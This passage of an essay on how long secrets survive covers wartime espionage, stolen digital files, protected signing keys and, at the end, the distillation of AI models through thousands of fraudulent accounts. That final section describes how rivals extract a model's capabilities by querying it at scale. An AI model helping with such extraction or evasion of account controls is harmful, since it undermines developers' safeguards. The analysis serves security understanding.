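The bigger difficulty in applying the model to espionage is that it estimates the chance of public exposure. Unlike a leaker such as Snowden, who wants the public to know, a spy tries to hide the disclosure even from the secret's owner. Cairncross revealed Ultra to Moscow without making it public. Public exposure also doesn't always give a secret to an enemy, as the newspaper story about Midway showed. Quist's rough numbers suggest that the two risks also differ in size. He left press leaks out of his formula, but thought that including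 them would raise the rate of deliberate disclosure ten- to a hundredfold.

### Whether secrets now have shorter lives

Swire (2015) argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets which would once have lasted 25 or 50 years now come out much sooner. He gave three reasons in a preview for Just Security. First, computers and the internet make it easier to publish leaks and piece together small clues, and amateur astronomers now track spy satellites. Second, intelligence agencies depend on contractors and technical staff who may feel little loyalty to them. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence community called Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company thought more than 90 percent of its employees would. Third, the agencies now break into networks, where defenders may detect them, instead of listening from outside.

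These are good reasons to expect more leaks, but the article contains no measurement of how long secrets last, and one would be hard to make. Any secret created in 2010 that the public knew about by 2015 had lasted five years at most, while those that will last thirty years were still secret. Recent secrets will therefore always seem shorter-lived than old ones, even if nothing has changed. Swire also wanted agencies to prepare for disclosure and be more open, so like the 1970 task force, he was arguing for a policy that is easier to justify if secrets are short-lived.

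The term "half-life" may also be misleading, because it implies that an old secret is just as likely to come out next year as a new one. A writer in IEEE-USA InSight imagines a half-life of 18 months, with half of today's secrets out after 18 months and half of the rest after another 18, but doubts that this is literally true. Grimes does assume in his model that a secret's age makes no difference, as long as the number of people who know it stays constant. For 10,000 people, the model gives a half-life of about 17 years at the lowest leak rate and nine months at the highest.

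Swire's comparison with the Cold War also confuses exposure to the public with loss to an adversary. He writes that where there were Soviet spies, "the leaks were to the other side, and not to the general public". Walker's keys were still secret from the public when the KGB had them. Even if leaks to the public have become more common since then, rival states don't necessarily get secrets sooner.

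Technology can also help the owner. Swire's *Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015) argues that the authorities should rely less on the threat of prosecution and more on technical measures that prevent leaks. Intelligence agencies already had some of these measures by then.

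## Which conditions did the protecting

Quist and Grimes tried to predict how long a secret would last mainly from the number of people who knew it. But thousands of people worked on Ultra and it still stayed secret from Germany, so something else must have helped. The cases so far suggest eight conditions that might protect a secret:

1. Few people hold it, and they work in separate compartments.
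2. The adversary doesn't know what to look for, or thinks it impossible.
3. The owner can disguise its use.
4. A thief needs physical access to it, or to someone who has it.
5. A thief also needs skill and industry to use what he steals.
6. Insiders are loyal, or counterintelligence catches those who aren't.
7. The secret loses its value before it gets out.
8. Nobody else discovers it independently.

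The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, is a good test because its secrets stayed safe from Germany and Japan but reached the Soviet Union. The guards, rules and staff were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference by themselves.

### Half a million workers

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. About a fifth of the workers building the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, left every month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. Only a couple of thousand at a time worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

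General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentation "the very heart of security". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how it was applied. His officers split up the plants' blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one part. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers. Most workers didn't know what their plant made, and those at one uranium plant got a false explanation.

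Security agents worked undercover as hotel clerks, bell captains and gamblers. Censors checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked American editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or plutonium, among other things. Groves had feared that such a request would do more harm than good. His fear was reasonable, since the request showed every newsroom in the country which words were sensitive.

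The rules hindered the work. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that they meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, another physicist, told Congress that without compartmentation the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier.

Groves relaxed the rules when he needed someone badly enough. In July 1943 he cleared Robert Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos, although a security officer had warned that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Oppenheimer was not one of the known spies at Los Alamos.

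### What the spies supplied

Groves's agents did catch some Soviet sources. In early 1943 they found that employees of the radiation laboratory at Berkeley were passing on information. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could into harmless jobs. The Chicago laboratory dismissed a man who was a reserve officer, and the Army posted him to northern Canada. Agents then learned that he had taken secret papers with him, recovered them from his baggage, and had him transferred to the Pacific.

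Manhattan Project agents handled more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance. Aftergood's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial information from getting out. But Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015) points out that Groves's security force never caught a spy at Los Alamos, where at least four worked.

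Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and a Communist, did the most for Moscow. He offered his services in late 1941 while working on the British bomb project, and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and told them that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion. The Soviets couldn't have found this problem themselves because they had no plutonium to test. The Americans solved it with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium too fast for it to blow itself apart first.

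Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. His reports on implosion were less detailed than Fuchs's, but Moscow could use them to check what Fuchs sent. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on implosion, passed what he knew through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who gave it to the Soviets.

Nobody outside government knew about the fourth spy until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him as Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineer whom the Army had sent to Los Alamos. In 1955 a lawyer who had been his go-between wrote a note saying that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", showed it to an FBI informant, and then burned it. It is still unclear what Seborer supplied.

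Secrets also leaked elsewhere. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working on a reactor in Canada, visited the Chicago laboratory several times and, in February 1945, passed on what he had learned. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents about the project at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

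Most of these people volunteered because they wanted to help the Soviet Union, not for money. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. Catching one would therefore not have led straight to the others.

### How much time Moscow saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans, and used nearly the same design. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. By that estimate, the test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and February 1951 at the earliest. That is close to the date of about 1951 that some physicists forecast in 1946, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. But Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948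 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, writes that the test came almost four years before national security experts expected it. An 18-month gain from espionage would explain well under half of that error.

The historian John Earl Haynes goes further in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, saying that the Soviets avoided all the American dead ends and needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower. The manpower claim is hard to accept. In the foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, cites official figures of more than 600,000 people in the Soviet project in 1951, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

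The Soviets' main problem was uranium, which spies at Los Alamos couldn't supply. In August 1945 they didn't know where they would get enough, though they had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, reportedly said that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If so, one lucky find saved nearly as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying, although the two savings may have overlapped.

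Kurchatov also had to hide his sources from his own scientists. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he fed them ideas from the stolen reports in meetings and seminars, and they repeated the research and came to admire his intuition. Protecting the sources this way, much as Britain did with Ultra, used up some of the time the spies had saved. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is quite difficult to quantify because the Soviets repeated the work.

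The bomb's design didn't stay secret for long. Before the first test on 16 July 1945, Moscow knew that the Americans were about to try a plutonium bomb, and had the date wrong by only six days. But the United States remained the only country with a bomb until 1949. The need for skill and industry prolonged that monopoly, though it didn't protect the secret.

### Why Germany and Japan learned so little

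German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and Germany and Japan both had small atomic projects, but their physicists heard only rumours of an Allied bomb. American counterintelligence deserves some of the credit, since it quickly caught most of the German spies in the United States. But it found no Axis espionage against the bomb project, so the project's compartments and undercover agents may never have faced a serious German attempt.

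Germany also lacked the kind of volunteers who helped Moscow. A physicist who had fled Hitler might sympathise with Stalin, but was very unlikely to help Germany. OSTI attributes the Soviet success mainly to this sympathy. The Soviets also put far more effort into spying on the United States than Germany did, so ideology doesn't fully explain their advantage.

The Soviets knew what to look for, too. In the autumn of 1941, their agents in Britain told Moscow that a bomb might be possible. The following April a young physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin because the sudden scarcity of British and American papers on fission had made him suspicious. Scientists in the United States had agreed to stop publishing them to keep the subject secret.

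The German physicists could have noticed the same gap in the journals. But Werner Heisenberg, whom the British were holding with several colleagues, at first refused to believe that the weapon dropped on Hiroshima was an atomic bomb. He was unsure how much uranium one would need. Historians disagree about whether he had made a mistake, had never tried hard to find out, or had hidden what he knew.

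### The cases side by side

The table shows whether each of the eight conditions was present in each case while the secret mattered. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Secret, and who might get it | Compartments | Adversary unaware or disbelieving | Use disguised | Physical access needed | Skill and industry needed | Loyal insiders | Value ended first | Not rediscovered | Outcome |
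|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra, Germany | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | kept |
| Ultra, Soviet Union | yes | ? | yes | yes | no | no | no | ? | lost from 1942 |
| Corona's purpose, Soviet Union | yes | no | no | no | no | ? | no | ? | lost by 1961 |
| Corona's camera, Soviet Union | yes | no | yes | yes | ? | ? | yes | ? | probably kept |
| F-117's shape and coating, Soviet Union | yes | no | no | yes | yes | ? | no | yes | probably kept until 1990 |
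| Atomic bomb, Germany and Japan | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | kept |
| Atomic bomb design, Soviet Union | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | lost by 1945 |
| Differential cryptanalysis, outside researchers | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | rediscovered by 1990 |
| Public-key cryptography, outside researchers | yes | yes | ? | yes | no | yes | ? | no | rediscovered by 1976 |
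| American reading of Soviet ciphers, Soviet Union | no | ? | ? | yes | no | no | no | ? | lost 1945–1947 |
| US Navy keys, Soviet Union | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | lost from 1967 |

Some of these marks are debatable. Ultra gets a "no" for rediscovery because a German lieutenant worked out in 1944 how to break Enigma, though he didn't learn that the Allies were doing it. The table leaves out the Soviet telegrams and the customers of Crypto AG because both relied on ciphers that were already weak, and none of the eight conditions covers protection that doesn't work.

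Compartments and the need for physical access were the only conditions present in all four cases where the owner kept, or probably kept, the secret. They may be necessary, but they weren't sufficient, because five of the seven lost secrets had compartments and six could be stolen only by someone with physical access. In four of those six cases, someone who already had access carried the secret out. The other two secrets were the cryptographic methods, which outsiders discovered without physical access.

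This table makes it hard to judge how much the need for physical access protected these secrets, because nearly every row has that condition. The secrets were on paper, in machines or in people's heads.

No other condition was necessary in every case. The Soviets knew about stealth aircraft for years but don't seem to have obtained the F-117's shape. Ultra stayed secret even though the Germans, had they learned of it, could have changed their ciphers without any special industry. No condition was sufficient by itself either, except the secret losing its value before it got out, which is sufficient by definition.

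### Conditions that need each other

A secret can escape through an insider, through its visible use or through somebody else's research, and a good defence against one of these doesn't stop the others. IBM's staff seem to have been loyal, but an Israeli team discovered differential cryptanalysis independently. Good cipher machines didn't protect the American navy's messages while Walker was selling the keys.

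Independent research can beat stolen information. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Moscow showed them to one group of physicists but not to the group that included Andrei Sakharov. According to Holloway, the Soviets tested Sakharov's design first, in 1953, and there is no evidence that he got it from spies.

Of these conditions, compartments and loyalty most clearly depend on each other. However strict the compartments are, somebody must know the whole design, and at Los Alamos those people included Fuchs. At Quist's rough rate of one spy per 100,000 people, the project's 485,000 workers would include about five spies and a laboratory of 2,000 would include 0.02, yet Los Alamos had at least four. Moscow was looking for sources there, and many physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war, so the people in the most important compartment were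 not a random sample of the workforce.

Disguise works best on an adversary who is already confident, as the Germans were in Enigma's security. The Soviets had little faith in Discoverer's cover story about carrying mice, so it did much less to protect Corona.

### Luck and other people's mistakes

Two Soviet delays had nothing to do with Groves. Moscow had a British report on how to build a bomb by October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected that his British agents were too good to be true. Stalin didn't order a research project until September 1942. Another Soviet source turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons, to the regret of his handlers.

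The closest Japan came to harming the project was an accident. On 10 March 1945, one of the bomb-carrying balloons it was sending across the Pacific hit a power line, and the reactors at Hanford briefly shut down. Nothing suggests that Japan had aimed at them.

Ultra needed a lot of this kind of luck. If the German navy had assigned its lieutenant to attack Enigma in 1941 instead of 1944, the Allies might have lost Ultra in the middle of the war, however carefully they disguised its use. A secret's owner can encourage an adversary's mistakes with a good cover story, but can't count on them.

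### Reading the conditions back into the outcomes

A sceptic could say that anyone who already knows which secrets survived can find conditions to fit. With only eleven cases, this is a serious problem. If someone filled in the eight columns by tossing a coin, the chance that a given column would say "yes" for all four surviving secrets is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the eight would do so is

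1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 40 percent.

Two of the conditions also nearly restate the result. We call insiders loyal when we know of no spy, and we can say a secret outlived its value only after we know how long it lasted.

Comparing how the same secret fared against two adversaries gives better evidence than the whole table, because much more is held constant. Ultra and the atomic bomb each stayed secret from Germany but reached the Soviet Union, even though each secret had the same owners and staff against both countries. In both cases, insiders who would not have helped Germany volunteered to help Moscow. But there are only two such comparisons, and both involve the same two adversaries in the same war, so they might mostly show that Soviet intelligence was better than German intelligence.

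Disloyal insiders or independent discovery accounted for six of the seven losses in the table, and these were the dangers that owners were least able to measure in advance. Groves could check whether he had divided the work into compartments, and he could judge fairly well how much industry a bomb required, but he had much less idea who was loyal. The project's leaders assumed that Germany, Japan and perhaps even the Soviet Union would learn of it sooner or later, and they were wrong about how much Germany and Japan would find out. In 1944 the project's historians wrote that it had stopped the spies, but Fuchs had already been working for Moscow for about three years. IBM couldn't know how close outsiders were to discovering differential cryptanalysis.

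## Digital secrets: files that were copied and keys that were not

A thief needed physical access to steal almost any of the secrets compared so far. Most technical secrets are now computer files, which an intruder can copy from another continent. The copy is as good as the original, and the original stays in place, so no missing file reveals the theft.

One person can also take far more digitally than on paper. Dongfan "Greg" Chung, an engineer at Boeing, carried secret documents home inside his newspaper and passed material to China. The FBI caught him after 27 years and found 250,000 pages in his house, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did it take so long to catch spy for China?* The CIA has equated 180 gigabytes with about 11.6 million pages of Microsoft Word, and at that rate Chung's pages would fill about four gigabytes. Scanned pages would take up more space but would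 still fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Su Bin and the aircraft files

Su Bin was a Chinese businessman whose small company, Lode-Tech, dealt in aircraft cables. Between October 2008 and March 2014, he helped two Chinese military officers steal data on American military aircraft. He pleaded guilty and received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*.

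One of the officers broke into the companies' networks and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su marked the ones worth having, the officer took them, and Su translated some into Chinese. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes one list of 1,467 pages, from which Su picked 146 files and folders. Unlike a spy with a camera, who has to worry about how much he can carry, the officer had access to more files than he could sensibly read, so he needed somebody who knew aircraft to choose among them.

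In May 2012 Su emailed his translation of part of a flight test plan for the F-35 fighter. Skilled staff had spent nearly 60,000 hours on the original, or about thirty years of one person's work.

It is unclear how much the group stole. The Register (2014) reported the hackers' own claim of 630,000 files on the C-17 transport aircraft, totaling 65 gigabytes. Kidwell, the historian of the Air Force's investigation service, gives the same number as fact in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. But the prosecutors cited a claim by the hackers that they had taken 85,000 files. Boeing denied that anyone had broken into its networks, according to the trade publication SC Media, although Su had admitted to conspiring to break into them. The prosecutors also conceded that they couldn't always tell which company had lost a file, because contractors shared files with each other.

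According to CNN (2019), the hackers were inside Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered them. If they took 65 gigabytes over that time, they averaged fewer than 700 bytes a second, about a short paragraph of text. They probably worked in bursts, but a large company could still easily overlook so little traffic.

Much of the material wasn't classified, but Kidwell argues that taken together it let the Chinese reverse-engineer many aircraft parts and save time on research and testing. That is plausible for parts, but the files would have contained no more tacit knowledge than the paper plans that earlier spies obtained.

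### The CIA's hacking tools

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's tools for breaking into computers, a collection it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had taken the files in the spring of 2016, and the agency learned of it from the announcement. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

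The task force put the volume at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It couldn't be more precise because nobody had monitored what people did on that network. Users shared administrators' passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments. The network had still passed the agency's own security checks. The CIA had better safeguards on its main office network, so the loss doesn't prove that such files can't be protected.

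The task force admitted that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's similar systems. Owners of secrets rarely admit so plainly that they can't tell whether a secret has been stolen.

The finished versions of the tools may have escaped the theft. The task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder that held them, called Gold. Gold was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools, although Gold held newer ones that were easier to use.

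Publication forced the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations and revealed its techniques to foreign adversaries, according to a *Washington Post* report that Schneier quotes in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security*.

### Tools that a target can record

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. The group said the tools came from the Equation Group, researchers' name for hackers widely believed to work for the NSA. It released a large final batch in April 2017. Others used the tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

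Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, how much they took, or when the NSA found out. In March 2017, a month before the final batch appeared, Microsoft fixed one of the Windows flaws the tools relied on, which suggests that someone had warned the company.

A hacking group called Buckeye already had some of the Equation Group's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team, describes Buckeye as Chinese. *Buckeye*, an analysis by the computer security company Symantec, reports that the group used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. DoublePulsar is an Equation Group program that gives an attacker a hidden way into a computer, and the Shadow Brokers didn't publish it until a year later.

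Buckeye's copy seems to have been newer than the published one, so it probably came from somewhere else. The group also never used the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, though one might expect it to have done so if it had stolen the whole collection. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it had recorded, perhaps during an Equation Group attack. An insider or a badly protected server could also explain it, but Symantec found less technical support for either. In Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec says that people had long discussed such a recovery in theory, but that it had never seen one before.

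If Symantec is right, the NSA lost the tool by using it. A hacking tool has to send something to the target's computers, and a watchful target can record it, whereas the Germans had nothing to examine when the Allies read an Enigma message. Recovered code is also much easier to reuse than the wreck of an F-117, from which the Serbs couldn't build another plane. Buckeye did still have to find its own Windows flaw to deliver DoublePulsar.

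The risk also grows with use. If each attack has a 2 percent chance of revealing the tool (an invented figure), the chance over fifty attacks is 64 percent. A state can save its best tools for a few important targets, but then it learns less from them. It also may not know that an adversary has captured a tool and that it should stop using it. Buckeye was using DoublePulsar in March 2016, but Symantec didn't publish its findings until 2019.

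### Keys that nobody needs to read

A person can copy anything he can read. One of Su's accomplices sent him photographs of a presentation about the F-22's missile launcher. Walker could photograph the navy's key lists because sailors had to read them to set their machines. An engineer has to read a drawing to build from it, and a programmer has to read a tool's source code to improve it. But nobody needs to read a modern cryptographic key, because only a machine uses it.

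A private signing key lets its owner attach a digital signature that anyone can check but nobody else can make. Suppose the two primes in the RSA system are 5 and 11, which multiply to 55. The private key is the power 7, while 55 and the power 3 are public. To sign the message 2, the owner calculates 2⁷, which is 128, and divides it by 55. The remainder, 18, is the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 18³, which is 5,832, and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2 and so matches the message. As with Cocks's method, real systems need much larger numbers.

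Banks, cloud companies and certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, often keep such keys in a hardware security module, a small computer in a hardened case. The module creates the private key itself, using its own source of random numbers. When a server needs a signature, it sends the data to the module, which computes the signature inside the case and sends it back. If the owner has set the module up properly, no command will make it send out the private key in readable form. Many modules also have sensors that cause the key to be erased if someone drills into the case.

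This works well partly because the secret is so small. Vannevar Bush denied that the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a slip of paper, but some signing keys are only 32 bytes long and would fit easily. The module therefore needs little memory and only a modest processor. Its answers are short too, and with a sound method they tell an attacker nothing useful about the key. (Sealing an AI model's weights in the same way would mean protecting a file billions of times larger.)

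A key's small size is a disadvantage if the key ever leaves the module. A thief might need days to export several terabytes, as with the CIA's Gold folder, but he could send 32 bytes in an instant or write them down.

### Ceremonies

The most important keys are root keys, which sign other keys. A browser that trusts a root key also trusts the keys signed with it. A thief with a root key could impersonate a great many websites, so owners usually keep their root keys offline and use them only a few times a year.

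The root key of the internet's domain name system, which translates names into addresses, is stored in hardware modules at two guarded sites in the United States. About four times a year, a group meets at one of the sites to use it. Each site has seven outside volunteers who hold the keys to boxes containing the modules' access cards, and at least three must attend. The organisers follow a published script and stream the ceremony live. In February 2020 they postponed a ceremony because they couldn't open a safe.

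Owners can divide a backup copy of a key in a similar way. Adi Shamir published a method in 1979. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, say 7. Give each holder a different point on the line, such as (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can redraw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone can draw a line through his point from any height, so he has learned nothing. (Real systems use remainders instead of a drawing, and a curve if they require three or more holders.)

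Suppose each of seven holders has a 1 percent chance of being willing to betray the key. If any one of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one would is about 7 percent. If it takes three, the chance that enough of them would is about 1 in 30,000. This assumes that the holders are independent, which the members of Walker's ring were not. An owner is therefore safer choosing strangers from different countries than colleagues from the same office.

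### The Microsoft key

In May 2023 hackers linked to China, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email hosted by the company. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an American government inquiry, they forged login tokens, which tell a server who a user is, with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. The hackers got into 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

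CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later tried to repeat the intrusion. It knew how the hackers had forged the tokens, but it couldn't forge one itself because it didn't have the key.

The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June, about a month after it began, using an alarm it had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alarm relied on logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion. The company then investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key, including the use of a quantum computer and an insider copying the key when it was created.

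That September, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when something fails. It later admitted that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. The hackers could have taken the key at any time between 2016 and May 2023, so Microsoft may have kept using a stolen key for several years.

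It is hard to say how much this counts against hardware modules, because nobody knows how the key got out or can be sure that a module would have prevented it. A crash dump can contain a key only if the key was in an ordinary computer's memory, which a module should prevent, and Microsoft thought the key could have been there. The board concluded that Microsoft had protected the key insufficiently, and it recommended isolated storage, with modules where feasible. But it accepted that traditional modules may not cope with the scale of some cloud services.

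Replacing the key would have helped wherever the hackers got it. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed, and later that year stopped replacing its consumer keys after a manual replacement caused a large outage. The board suggested replacing keys automatically, for example every month. A stolen key would then work for at most a month, unless the thief could keep stealing new ones, as Walker did. Few other secrets can be made worthless on a schedule, since most are like an aircraft's design, which an air force can't change every month.

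### Other ways round the seal

The security industry links Storm-0558 to a 2011 theft from RSA, the company that made SecurID tokens. Tens of millions of people used these small devices, which display a changing login code generated from a secret key inside. The seal on each device protected only the copy of the key inside it, and the hackers didn't have to open any devices because they stole keys from RSA.

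In December 2025, CISA and its partners described a more recent case in which Chinese state hackers were inside one organisation's network from April 2024 until at least September 2025 and exported cryptographic keys from a server that handled logins.

An intruder can also use a sealed key without taking it. In 2011 one broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained more than 500 false certificates, although the company kept its signing keys in hardware modules. He had taken over computers that could send requests to the modules, and a module processes an unauthorized request like any other if it arrives in the same way. After such an intrusion, the owner can lock the intruder out and know that he has no copy of the key. This helped DigiNotar little, because browsers stopped trusting its certificates and it went bankrupt within weeks of the discovery.

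As far as anyone knows, most well-guarded signing keys have never been stolen. The evidence is somewhat better than for ordinary files, because a thief gains little from a signing key until he uses it, and using it produces a token or certificate that the owner never issued. Google now records each login credential it issues wherever it can, so it can reject one that has a valid signature but no record. Using a stolen key that only decrypts messages leaves no such evidence, which is one reason Walker went undetected for so long. But a thief can also keep a stolen signing key unused, and the board couldn't rule out that Storm-0558 had taken others from Microsoft.

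## What a model reveals when it is sold as a service

A hardware module can sign millions of documents without revealing its key. An AI model also runs on a guarded computer and answers outside requests, but its answers are much longer than signatures, and each one shows a customer a little of what the model can do.

The Allies limited a similar risk with Ultra by restricting who saw it and how they acted on it. An AI company would lose money if it restricted its model this way, because it has to sell as many answers as it can to pay for an expensive training run.

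Selling access to a model reveals its behaviour as well as its existence and performance, because customers can choose questions and see how it answers. Codebreakers attacking DES needed the encrypted versions of messages they had chosen and could rarely get them, whereas AI companies sell the equivalent access by subscription. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, though some developers hide most of that text. The weights stay on the company's servers, and ordinary answers don't contain them.

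### Learning from the answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and adjusts the student's weights until its answers are similar to the teacher's. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. They call it adversarial distillation when a rival does it without permission. The American think tank CNAS (2026) lists it separately from industrial espionage.

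Someone who copies a model by training on its answers gets similar behaviour from different weights. For example, a teacher model with only two weights, 2 and 6, might multiply any number it receives by both. A customer who enters 5 gets 60, so he knows that the model multiplies by 12. He can train a student model with the weights 3 and 4 that always gives the right answer, but he can't work out from any number of questions that the original weights were 2 and 6. A real model has vastly more weights, and vastly more combinations of them produce almost the same answers.

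A student can also match the teacher on every question the copier asked and still fail on others. If the teacher squares its input and the copier asks only about 0 and 1, a student that repeats its input looks perfect, but it answers 3 instead of 9 when given 3. The copier therefore needs many well-chosen questions. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, how good the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power he has. Someone who stole the weights would have all the teacher's abilities at once, including those he hadn't thought to ask about.

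Tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may show this difference. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart measured how far it could exploit known flaws in Chrome. It scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. It never gained full control of the target, but the American models did in 20 of 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the gap. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so a copier using the public versions could not have collected many of the answers that produced the higher score. But Moonshot may also have had fewer chips or spent less effort on hacking skills, and it denies having made Kimi K3 by distillation.

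### 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

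That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. The copiers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

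On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming these three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They considered distillation central to how these companies develop models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. They also disputed DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

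The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of the campaigns isn't the same as directing them. Even if everything in the advisory is true, the companies may have been copying a competitor for their own reasons, with officials who knew and didn't stop them.

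China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It said American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a monopoly. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength".

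The Commerce Ministry has a point about double standards on distillation itself. But American companies can distil open Chinese models without using fake accounts, and the ministry doesn't mention the fraudulent accounts in its statement. It does complain that American user agreements contain unfair geographical restrictions, which sounds more like an excuse for evading them than a denial.

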